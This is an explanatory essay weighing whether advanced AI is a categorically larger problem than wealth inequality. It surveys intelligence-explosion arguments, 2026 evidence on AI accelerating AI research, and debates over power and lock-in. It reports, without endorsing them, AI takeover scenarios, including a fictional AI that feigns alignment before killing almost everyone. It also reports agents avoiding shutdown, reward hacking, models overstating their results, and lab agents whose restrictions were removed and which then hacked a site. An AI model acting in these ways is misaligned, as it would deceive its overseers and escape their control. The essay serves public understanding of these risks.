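# Is Advanced AI a Different Order of Problem from Wealth Inequality?

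## What does the claim compare, and what would "categorically larger" mean?

Several leading AI companies aim to build machines that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers and writers think such a machine could determine whether humanity has a future and, if so, who or what shapes it. Some of them also say the problem this poses is categorically larger than wealth inequality or other centuries-old social problems. The claim compares an event that may never happen with a condition that already affects billions of people and that economists can measure.

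The blogger Scott Alexander made the comparison in passing in January 2025, in reply to an essay about capital after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). That essay, L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), argued that AI able to replace human labour would entrench existing powers. Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, retold this as an argument about wealth. In his version, once machines do all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get ahead by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune grows at about the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly where it was when the machines arrived. Alexander had several doubts about this forecast, the first being that AI might kill everyone. He wrote that some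 people might consider this "a deeper problem than wealth inequality", and that it constantly surprised him how few did.

He did not say what makes it deeper. The remark is half a joke, and a joke doesn't need an explanation. But anyone who uses it as an argument has to define "deeper" or "categorically larger", because people use such words to mean at least four different things.

### The terms

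A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition to prohibit building one until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it, uses nearly the same definition. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also include the power to bring about "revolutionary technological and economic advances". This makes a large effect part of the definition, but whether great skill at intellectual tasks leads to great power over the world is one of the points in dispute. The narrower definition is therefore fairer for testing the claim.

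Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early hypothetical example of alignment failing. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process.

That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), explains why extinction alone is the wrong test. Humanity will die out some day, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature end can count. And some outcomes that leave people alive would be about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges,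 or an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Greaves grants that philosophers dispute how bad an early extinction would be, but adds that those who doubt it would be a great loss may still count permanent tyranny as a catastrophe of this order.

Wealth inequality is the unequal ownership of assets such as houses, land, shares and savings. It differs from unequal income, because a young surgeon may earn a high salary and still owe more than she owns, while a retired farmer may own valuable land and earn very little. It also differs from poverty. If one person owns $1,000 and another owns $1 million, and both fortunes grow tenfold, the poorer person becomes much less poor. But the richer person still owns a thousand times as much, and the gap has grown from $999,000 to $9.99 million.

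Alexander considers the same thing at a much larger scale, in a society so rich that a little redistribution lets its poorest members live like kings while a few immortal trillionaires own most of the wealth. Whether anything is wrong with such a society depends on one's politics. Bostrom and colleagues observe that economic equality is a central aim of some ideologies, while under others the state should do little more than relieve the most extreme poverty. Someone with the second view may think inequality is a fairly small problem even before comparing it with AI.

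The two sides of the comparison also overlap. If a few people owned the whole world forever and kept most people in misery, that would be both the most extreme form of wealth inequality and an existential catastrophe of the kind on Greaves's list. The comparison is clearest between a catastrophe from AI and wealth inequality as it has existed so far, which rises and falls.

### Four readings

The plainest reading is that AI's effect would be larger by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten, a hundred or more. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. He multiplied the two to get a hundredfold, which conveys the scale he has in mind but isn't a measurement.

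Someone can believe in an effect of that size without believing it would be permanent. They could expect AI to cause a disaster on the scale of a world war, far worse than any recession, and still expect humanity to recover. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable.

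If the claim is about permanence, AI differs from wealth inequality because nobody could undo its effect, and "categorically" is meant almost literally. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), giving six types he calls "qualitatively distinct". A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom did not classify wealth inequality, but by his tests it would be global and endurable for as long as societies remain able to reduce it.

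The Cold War is a real example of people reasoning by category. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, describe it in *Keep the Coalition Large*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear annihilation as "different in kind" from ideological defeat. They could therefore agree on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

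However, permanence matters little if the effect is small. Bostrom's later version of the grid, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes the loss of one species of beetle, which affects all future generations but which hardly anyone would notice. A vast and permanent change also does not necessarily solve other problems. In the future that Alexander was responding to, AI has irreversibly transformed the economy, but wealth is still unequal.

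A bolder reading, *settlement*, is that the outcome of AI settles every other problem, including inequality. When *Superintelligence* appeared, the Oxford Martin School (2014) quoted its author, Bostrom, as saying that "whether we succeed or fail" this is "probably the last challenge we will ever face". If everyone dies, inequality trivially ends because nobody is left to be rich or poor. If humanity succeeds, the claim holds only if an aligned superintelligence would deal with whatever problems remain, and that needs an argument.

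Hassabis, for example, stops short of it. He accepts AI's magnitude but leaves open how its benefits will be distributed. His 2010 business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then "use it to solve everything else". He told his Stanford audience that by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science. He also said that AI's benefits must reach everyone, asked how anyone was going to bring that about, and called on economists to start work. Even if the technology went right, he said, the economics would remain, and after that the questions about meaning and purpose.

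In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat the same matter more systematically. Their list of "grand challenges" includes the concentration of power, the lock-in of values and AI takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes), and they ask when people can leave such challenges to an aligned superintelligence. Among the complications they examine are that some challenges arise early and some opportunities to act close early. Who owns the AI companies when superintelligence arrives could well be a question of this kind. If so, waiting for a superintelligence to settle it would leave the decision to the existing owners.

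*Priority.* Finally, people may mean that AI should come first in attention and money. Bostrom comes close to this when he writes that one can make a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above "any other global public good". But he considers his rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, at best a rule of thumb, because there are other moral ends.

A weaker version of the claim is more common. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which MIRI's *The Problem* quotes, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put AI in the same category as those risks and did not ask for it to take priority over them.

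A problem does not necessarily deserve priority even if it would settle every other problem. Bostrom mentions a collapse of the vacuum of space, which might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach Earth at any moment. It would settle every human problem, but there is no reason to fund work on it because nobody could stop it.

### Size, expected size and the next dollar

Much confusion about the claim comes from not distinguishing three quantities: how large an effect would be if it happened, how large it is after accounting for the chance that it will not happen, and how much good an extra dollar or hour would do.

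About eight billion people are alive, so the size of human extinction, leaving aside future generations, is about eight billion deaths. Its expected size is that number multiplied by the probability of extinction. (In general, expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.) The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, which makes four billion expected deaths. At 1% the figure is 80 million, and at one in a million it is 8,000. A problem that is certain to kill ten million people is 800 times smaller than extinction, but its expected size is larger if the chance of extinction is below one in 800.

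So the size of the worst case cannot settle the comparison alone. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, separate from scope and severity, and says existential risks are more serious than other risks "for any fixed probability". Wealth inequality already exists, so its probability is one. The probability of catastrophe from AI is a matter of judgement, and the published estimates do not all rest on the same assumptions. Irving gives his overall estimate, while MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the probability of extinction above 90%, assuming governments mount no aggressive response in the near term.

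The value of an extra dollar is a separate question from the size of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion dollars of safety research would lower the chance of extinction from 50% to 49.9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million expected lives. If the same billion dollars lowered the chance by only one part in ten billion, the problem would be just as big, but the money would save less than one expected life, and almost any competent programme for the poor would do better. A tax lawyer who accepts Irving's 50% may reasonably keep working on tax havens if she knows how to close one and has no idea how to make an AI safe. Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make it significantly more or less probable.

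This arithmetic can include benefits as well as harms. Bostrom and colleagues expect a superintelligence that goes well to bring great improvements in health and lifespan, and economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe" for the extreme case, an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Once benefits count, AI stands out for the large difference in value between its best and worst outcomes. Optimists and pessimists can be equally confident of this, though they will disagree about whether to hurry AI's development.

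Taking superintelligence seriously may also change how much inequality matters, possibly by making it matter more. Bostrom and colleagues offer a way to think about this without first agreeing on politics. Let *X* be the emphasis that a person thinks states should give to economic equality today, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. Then *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) is the emphasis the same person should favour in those circumstances. The function might add something to *X*, or it might make some dimensions of inequality stop mattering and others matter more than they do now. An egalitarian and a libertarian would start from different values of *X*, but both could conclude that equality should get more emphasis than they favour today.

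### The charge of distraction

Critics often say that people who make the claim draw attention away from problems that already hurt people. Whether they do is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, where they call the threat "uniquely pressing" for two main reasons. First, investors are spending vast sums on making AI more capable, whereas nobody pays engineers millions of dollars a year to design superviruses. Second, they think AI brings wealth and power up to some threshold at which it kills everyone, and nobody knows where that threshold is. These reasons bear more on the threat's urgency than on its size, since a nuclear war might kill as many people even though companies are not competing to build ever larger bombs.

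They write that this issue "must be dealt with", but that they "aren't saying that other issues should be ignored". The other issues they name in that passage are nuclear war and bioterrorism. They don't mention wealth inequality there, though nothing in their reasoning excludes it. After his remark about extinction, Alexander discusses how the ownership structure of AI companies and wealth taxes could prevent lasting inequality.

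Yudkowsky and Soares ask campaigners to keep the issues apart. In *Keep the Coalition Large* they urge people who care about other AI-related problems to work on them, but not to require others to agree about those problems before joining the effort to stop superintelligence. This is sensible advice for building a coalition, since people who disagree about drone warfare or AI art can still agree that they don't want to die. It is harder to follow for anyone who thinks concentrated wealth helps drive the race to build superintelligence, because for them a campaign against the race is already partly a campaign about wealth.

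## How could an AI smarter than people come to decide humanity's future?

Nobody has written an official version of the argument that a superintelligence could settle humanity's future. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that there is "no standard argument to respond to". (They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and critics had told them that their work would destroy the world.) Still, most versions share four premises:

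1. AI can come to exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.
2. AI that does AI research speeds up the improvement of AI.
3. AI that is far more capable than people can give far more power over events than people have ever had.
4. Whoever or whatever holds that power shapes what happens to humanity afterwards.

Under these premises, the power could end up with an AI, a company or a government. The argument that AIs would take over also needs the premise that some of them would try to take control away from people.

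### Where the argument comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means very rapid AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

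In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether each improvement would be as easy as the last, a question Good had not raised. He defined the speed at which an AI improves as "optimization power" (roughly, the amount and quality of research effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the next improvement is). AI that does AI research increases optimization power. But if easy ideas run out quickly enough, recalcitrance grows faster and progress slows down anyway.

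Gorillas are stronger than people, but because people are more intelligent, gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. Bostrom thought people could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. A project that got far enough ahead of its rivals would have what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.

MIRI has since given several reasons to expect that AI will not stop at human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best in less than a year. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training that used no human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A larger human brain was hard to evolve because it would need a much wider birth canal, which would make it hard to walk upright, but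 engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

Go is an easy case because it has fixed rules and a program can play itself millions of times. The example is good evidence that human ability isn't a natural limit, but we can't infer much from it about how fast AI will pass people in fields where practice is slow and people disagree about what counts as success.

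### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen to technology in general once AI can do the work of human researchers. Their argument does not require a machine that redesigns itself overnight.

Their answer depends on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about twenty-five-fold a year, more than 500 times as fast, because models get better, running them gets cheaper and companies keep buying chips. While AI supplies only a small share of all research effort, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes about as much as all human researchers, the total begins to grow at close to AI's rate.

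At 4% growth a year, research effort multiplies about fiftyfold in a century. If it grew twenty-five-fold a year, that would take about fifteen months. Even if growth slowed to fivefold a year, it would take less than two and a half years. So the trends could weaken a great deal, and research could meet many obstacles, without making a century of progress in ten years implausible on these grounds.

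MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the past century squeezed into ten years. On that scale, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb would take about eight months. They call the acceleration "asymmetric" because human institutions would not speed up with the technology. A parliament with a five-year term would have to deal with fifty years of inventions before the next election.

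### When a feedback loop runs away

A simple model that forecasters often use makes Bostrom's fraction precise. Suppose AIs do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, and that their capability is the amount of research they do in a month. Let *r* be the number of times capability doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of capability then takes 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

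If the first doubling of capability takes a year and *r* is 2, each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. The doublings keep getting shorter until, about three years and five months after the start, the model predicts infinite capability and no longer describes anything real. If *r* is 1, capability doubles once a year indefinitely. If *r* is one half, the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on, so growth keeps slowing.

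Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it may fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. A real explosion would also run into limits on chips and electricity, so its importance depends on how many doublings would happen before then.

### The evidence in late 2026

The most direct evidence that the loop has started is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have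 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

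METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast as before, it would be improving only 1.2 times as fast without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

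Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

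A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the lab's own progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). However, in an interview that The News International published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

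The two labs may differ, or they may be measuring different things. Writing code is also only part of research, and having a good idea may be the harder part. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results aren't directly comparable because they had already been exposed to the method. Epoch also gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a verdict of "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief* on whether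 AI could automate Epoch.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that to change soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so their forecast and METR's assessment probably aren't independent signs of an explosion.

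Together, these findings make it likely that AI now speeds up AI research at one leading lab, at least on tasks with clear answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a much larger and broader change, in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade. That would require technology in general to advance at ten times its usual pace, whereas doubling the pace of AI progress for ten years would bring twenty years of progress in AI alone.

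### Can AI exceed people at everything?

Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued about this through the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates reward zingers over truth, but he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence mainly because it treats intelligence as a single quantity, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and on to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can't know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

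Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs nothing so grand. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no reason it should do so just below the human level. He also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills.

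Alexander also attacked Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. Later models handled such sums easily, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker also said in 2022 that even if larger models did avoid the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. So the evidence counts heavily against his forecast but much less against his theory of what intelligence is.

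The theory, though, doesn't support Pinker's conclusion, because a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others can still be better than people at nearly all of them. His point about experiments is stronger, but it mainly concerns speed. A superintelligent biologist studying aging would have to wait for the mice to grow old, while a superintelligent AI researcher would wait much less, because most experiments on AI run on computers. This is one reason to expect AI research to speed up before the rest of science does.

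The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more practical objection. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible, and that simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. The labs reply that their models will work out the remaining steps. Newport calls this a "trope" from the 1960s, referring to Good's idea, and a way to discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

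METR's data provide the kind of technical detail that Newport found missing, and they suggest that models do help build better models. But Epoch's test supports him. If superintelligence needs many new ideas, as he believes, models that recover 2% or 15% of the value of one recent idea won't soon supply them all. Those figures come from two particular models in 2026, though, and progress is fast, so they are weaker evidence about what models will do in 2030.

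Some sceptics object mostly to the dates. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea that people might be extinct by 2030, but insists that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. Someone can agree with him about 2030 and still accept the premise that AI will exceed people at everything, since it sets no deadline.

### Does capability bring power?

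Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the argument is wrong to infer power from intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have far more of it than Stone Age people did, with much the same brains, because they have better technology and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such technology that people will use. They therefore argue that a superintelligence should be compared with people who have capable AI systems of their own, not with unaided humans.

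Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are slow to put new AI capabilities to use. Factory owners took decades to profit from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories and reorganise the work. Hospitals, banks and armies are slower still to trust new systems with important decisions. People can decide at each stage how much authority to give an AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on keeping capability from turning into power.

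Their essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A recent result weakens the forecasting part of that prediction. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots had finished in a statistical tie on the forecasting site Metaculus. About a year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie doesn't show that AI outperforms people, but anyone who relies on people staying level has to explain why the bots would stop gaining on them.

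Pinker also argues that AI depends on people, a point Robbins (2026) summarises in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical imitation of Ayn Rand. People make the chips and generate the electricity that AI runs on, so they can cut it off, and Pinker regards this as insurance against an apocalypse. But Alexander expects people to hand power to AI themselves.

*AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project in 2025, gives an example. In its darker ending, as Pinker (2026) quotes it in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI waits until people think the alignment problem is solved. It brings cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a soaring stock market, and covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. Then it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about what will happen,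 but it answers Pinker's point about electricity, because by the time the AI attacks, it has its own power supply, which it got without overpowering anyone.

So the disagreement is largely about whether people will keep the authority they now have. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability alone would not give an AI control of a power station. But their safeguards work only while somebody has a reason to keep them. A company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a general may fear losing to a rival army for the same reason. Google's figures describe an intermediate stage, in which AI writes most of the code but people are still involved in 88% of the changes. Whether that share falls to 10% over the next few years would be good evidence about which side is right.

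The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the economy could limit what a smarter AI can do. In *Two contrasting models of "intelligence" and future growth* (2022), he distinguishes cognitive ability from the wider ability to achieve goals, which depends on many skills, tools and resources across the economy. Better thinking helps with some of these, but mines, factories and power lines are still needed, and the slowest of them can hold back the rest. Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, discusses a similar worry, that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns.

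Bottlenecks can severely limit how much AI speeds up research. If thinking takes half the time needed to develop a new medicine and trials take the other half, an AI that thinks instantly makes development only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI has to eliminate 90% of the total time. The enormous growth in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe cannot remove this bottleneck by itself, because more thinking does not shorten a trial that has to last five years. The extra research could help indirectly, for example by finding better ways to predict which drugs will work, or by designing robots that run more trials at once.

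However, bottlenecks limit economic growth more than they limit power. Breaking into a country's military networks or designing a dangerous virus does not require doubling the world's steel output first. Vinding gives a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would make the economy grow explosively within months, but a weaker reason to think that people could safely live alongside a hostile superintelligence.

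### Would an AI want power?

Nothing so far implies that an AI would try to take control. In an older statement reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power. He thinks the two merely happened to occur together in humans. He adds that a system that turned people into paperclips in pursuit of a single goal would be artificially stupid, and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and put it in charge.

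The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer, win at chess or make paperclips can pursue it more effectively with more money and computers, and can't pursue it at all once someone switches it off. The AI would have this reason to seek power even if it didn't enjoy power or have any instinct for dominance.

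Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this reply conflates three claims of very different strength: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. Only the third claim leads to catastrophe, and the first two don't establish it. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back from taking over the world for similar reasons.

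Misalignment alone does not make an AI a threat. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. A catastrophe would require an AI that places far too little value on humanity keeping control, or values something else so much that it disregards the loss. He grants that training can produce odd goals in simple systems. One agent, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

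Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved, in a simplified model, that under most possible reward functions the best strategy tends to keep options open. Being switched off closes options, so many agents would have some reason to avoid it. Thorstad points out that this doesn't show they would go to catastrophic lengths to avoid it.

Thorstad's distinctions are useful, and believers in AI takeover should adopt them. His evidence from GPT-4o is less convincing. It shows that a model knows the right answer, but people who fear takeover are worried about what a more capable model will do when it has real opportunities and a strong incentive. As he says himself, a system that wanted to disempower humanity probably wouldn't announce it. The argument also may not need a "wide range" of dangerous agents, because one badly aligned system might be enough if capability really brings great power.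 Very few people try to conquer their neighbours, for example, but a few have succeeded and millions have died.

Carelessness makes that more likely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's experiments with AI agents led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Newport blames the company. He says it added dangerous features to the agents, removed restrictions and contained them poorly, all to do well on a hacking test. He sees this as a reason to worry about cyberattacks, not extinction. But even on his account, a leading lab was negligent with agents it was deliberately trying to make more capable.

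Pinker also objects that the argument depends on a long chain of assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people worried about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already estimated the probability of each step in such a chain. The steps were that, by 2070, people would be able to build powerful AI agents (65%), that they would have strong incentives to do so (80%), that aligned agents would be much harder to build (40%), that misaligned ones would seek power in high-impact ways (65%), that people would lose control entirely as a result (40%), and that this would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they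 give about 5%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several plausible steps can give a small number, and a long story deserves less confidence than any one part of it. But the result can change a lot with new evidence. If the first two steps were certain, the same figures for the remaining steps would give about 10%, and those two steps look closer to certain in 2026 than they did in 2021. Carlsmith's chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In Robbins's summary, Pinker responds that such estimates are "moods with decimal points".

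### What the claim cannot do without

The claim that advanced AI could decide humanity's future does not depend on an intelligence explosion. AI could also surpass the best humans after decades of steady work, say in 2060. An explosion would give people less warning and make it easier for one project to get far ahead of all the others. In a slower transition, several rivals would probably have AIs of similar ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people who use AI themselves would be most reassuring in that case.

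The claim also doesn't depend on AIs wanting power, unless it is specifically about an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence, and ambitious people already have a motive to seek power. If Thorstad is right, AIs are less likely to take over, but people could still use a superintelligence to do so.

For AI to decide humanity's future, it would have to exceed people across a wide enough range of tasks, and there would have to be a way for that ability to become power over events. Recent progress makes the first condition fairly easy to believe, though nobody knows when it would be met. The second depends much more on choices that people haven't made yet, such as whether to let AI systems run factories, networks and weapons without supervision. Someone who accepts the first condition but expects people to keep those decisions for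 themselves can consistently reject the rest of the argument.

The last premise is almost trivial if it means only that the powerful influence the future, as Roman emperors and the inventors of the steam engine did. The claim that AI's effect would be permanent needs further argument, because superior intelligence does not by itself stop later generations from undoing what its holder did.

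## Would the outcome be permanent?

The effects of very large historical events usually fade. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, but the population recovered within roughly two centuries. If later generations could undo a transformation by AI, it would be another event of this kind.

The claim that AI could settle humanity's whole future therefore depends on lock-in, which occurs when a state of the world, such as a set of values or rulers, becomes practically impossible to change. The philosopher William MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind the comparison: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history moves from an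 early plastic period to a later rigid one.

### If everyone dies

No later generation can reverse human extinction, because there is no later generation. Nobody disputes that this loss would be permanent for humanity.

Human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together these guesses leave at most about a one in four chance that it would stay empty. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humans should therefore value the distant-future benefits of preventing extinction about 75% less than if there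 were no replacements.

An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. How bad that would be in the long run depends on what that civilisation would be like. MacAskill suspects that most readers would think it worse than a human one. But he points out that anyone who makes this judgement has compared two lasting futures, and so can hardly call it hopeless to compare futures in which people survive.

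### How an order could last forever

Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, thought lock-in was one of the weakest points of his argument. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report backed it up, though he had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. MacAskill's essay summarises it and adds further mechanisms.

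The three of them count a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. This definition is looser than the one Robin Hanson attributes to MacAskill in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where lock-in is the moment when the values that control actions stop changing. On the looser definition, whether America or China dominates the world after superintelligence could have permanent effects even if the winner's government kept evolving.

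Past rulers lost control of the future when they died, when their successors wanted other things, when their institutions stopped serving their purposes, or when rebels or foreigners overthrew them. The argument for lock-in is that AI could remove all of these causes.

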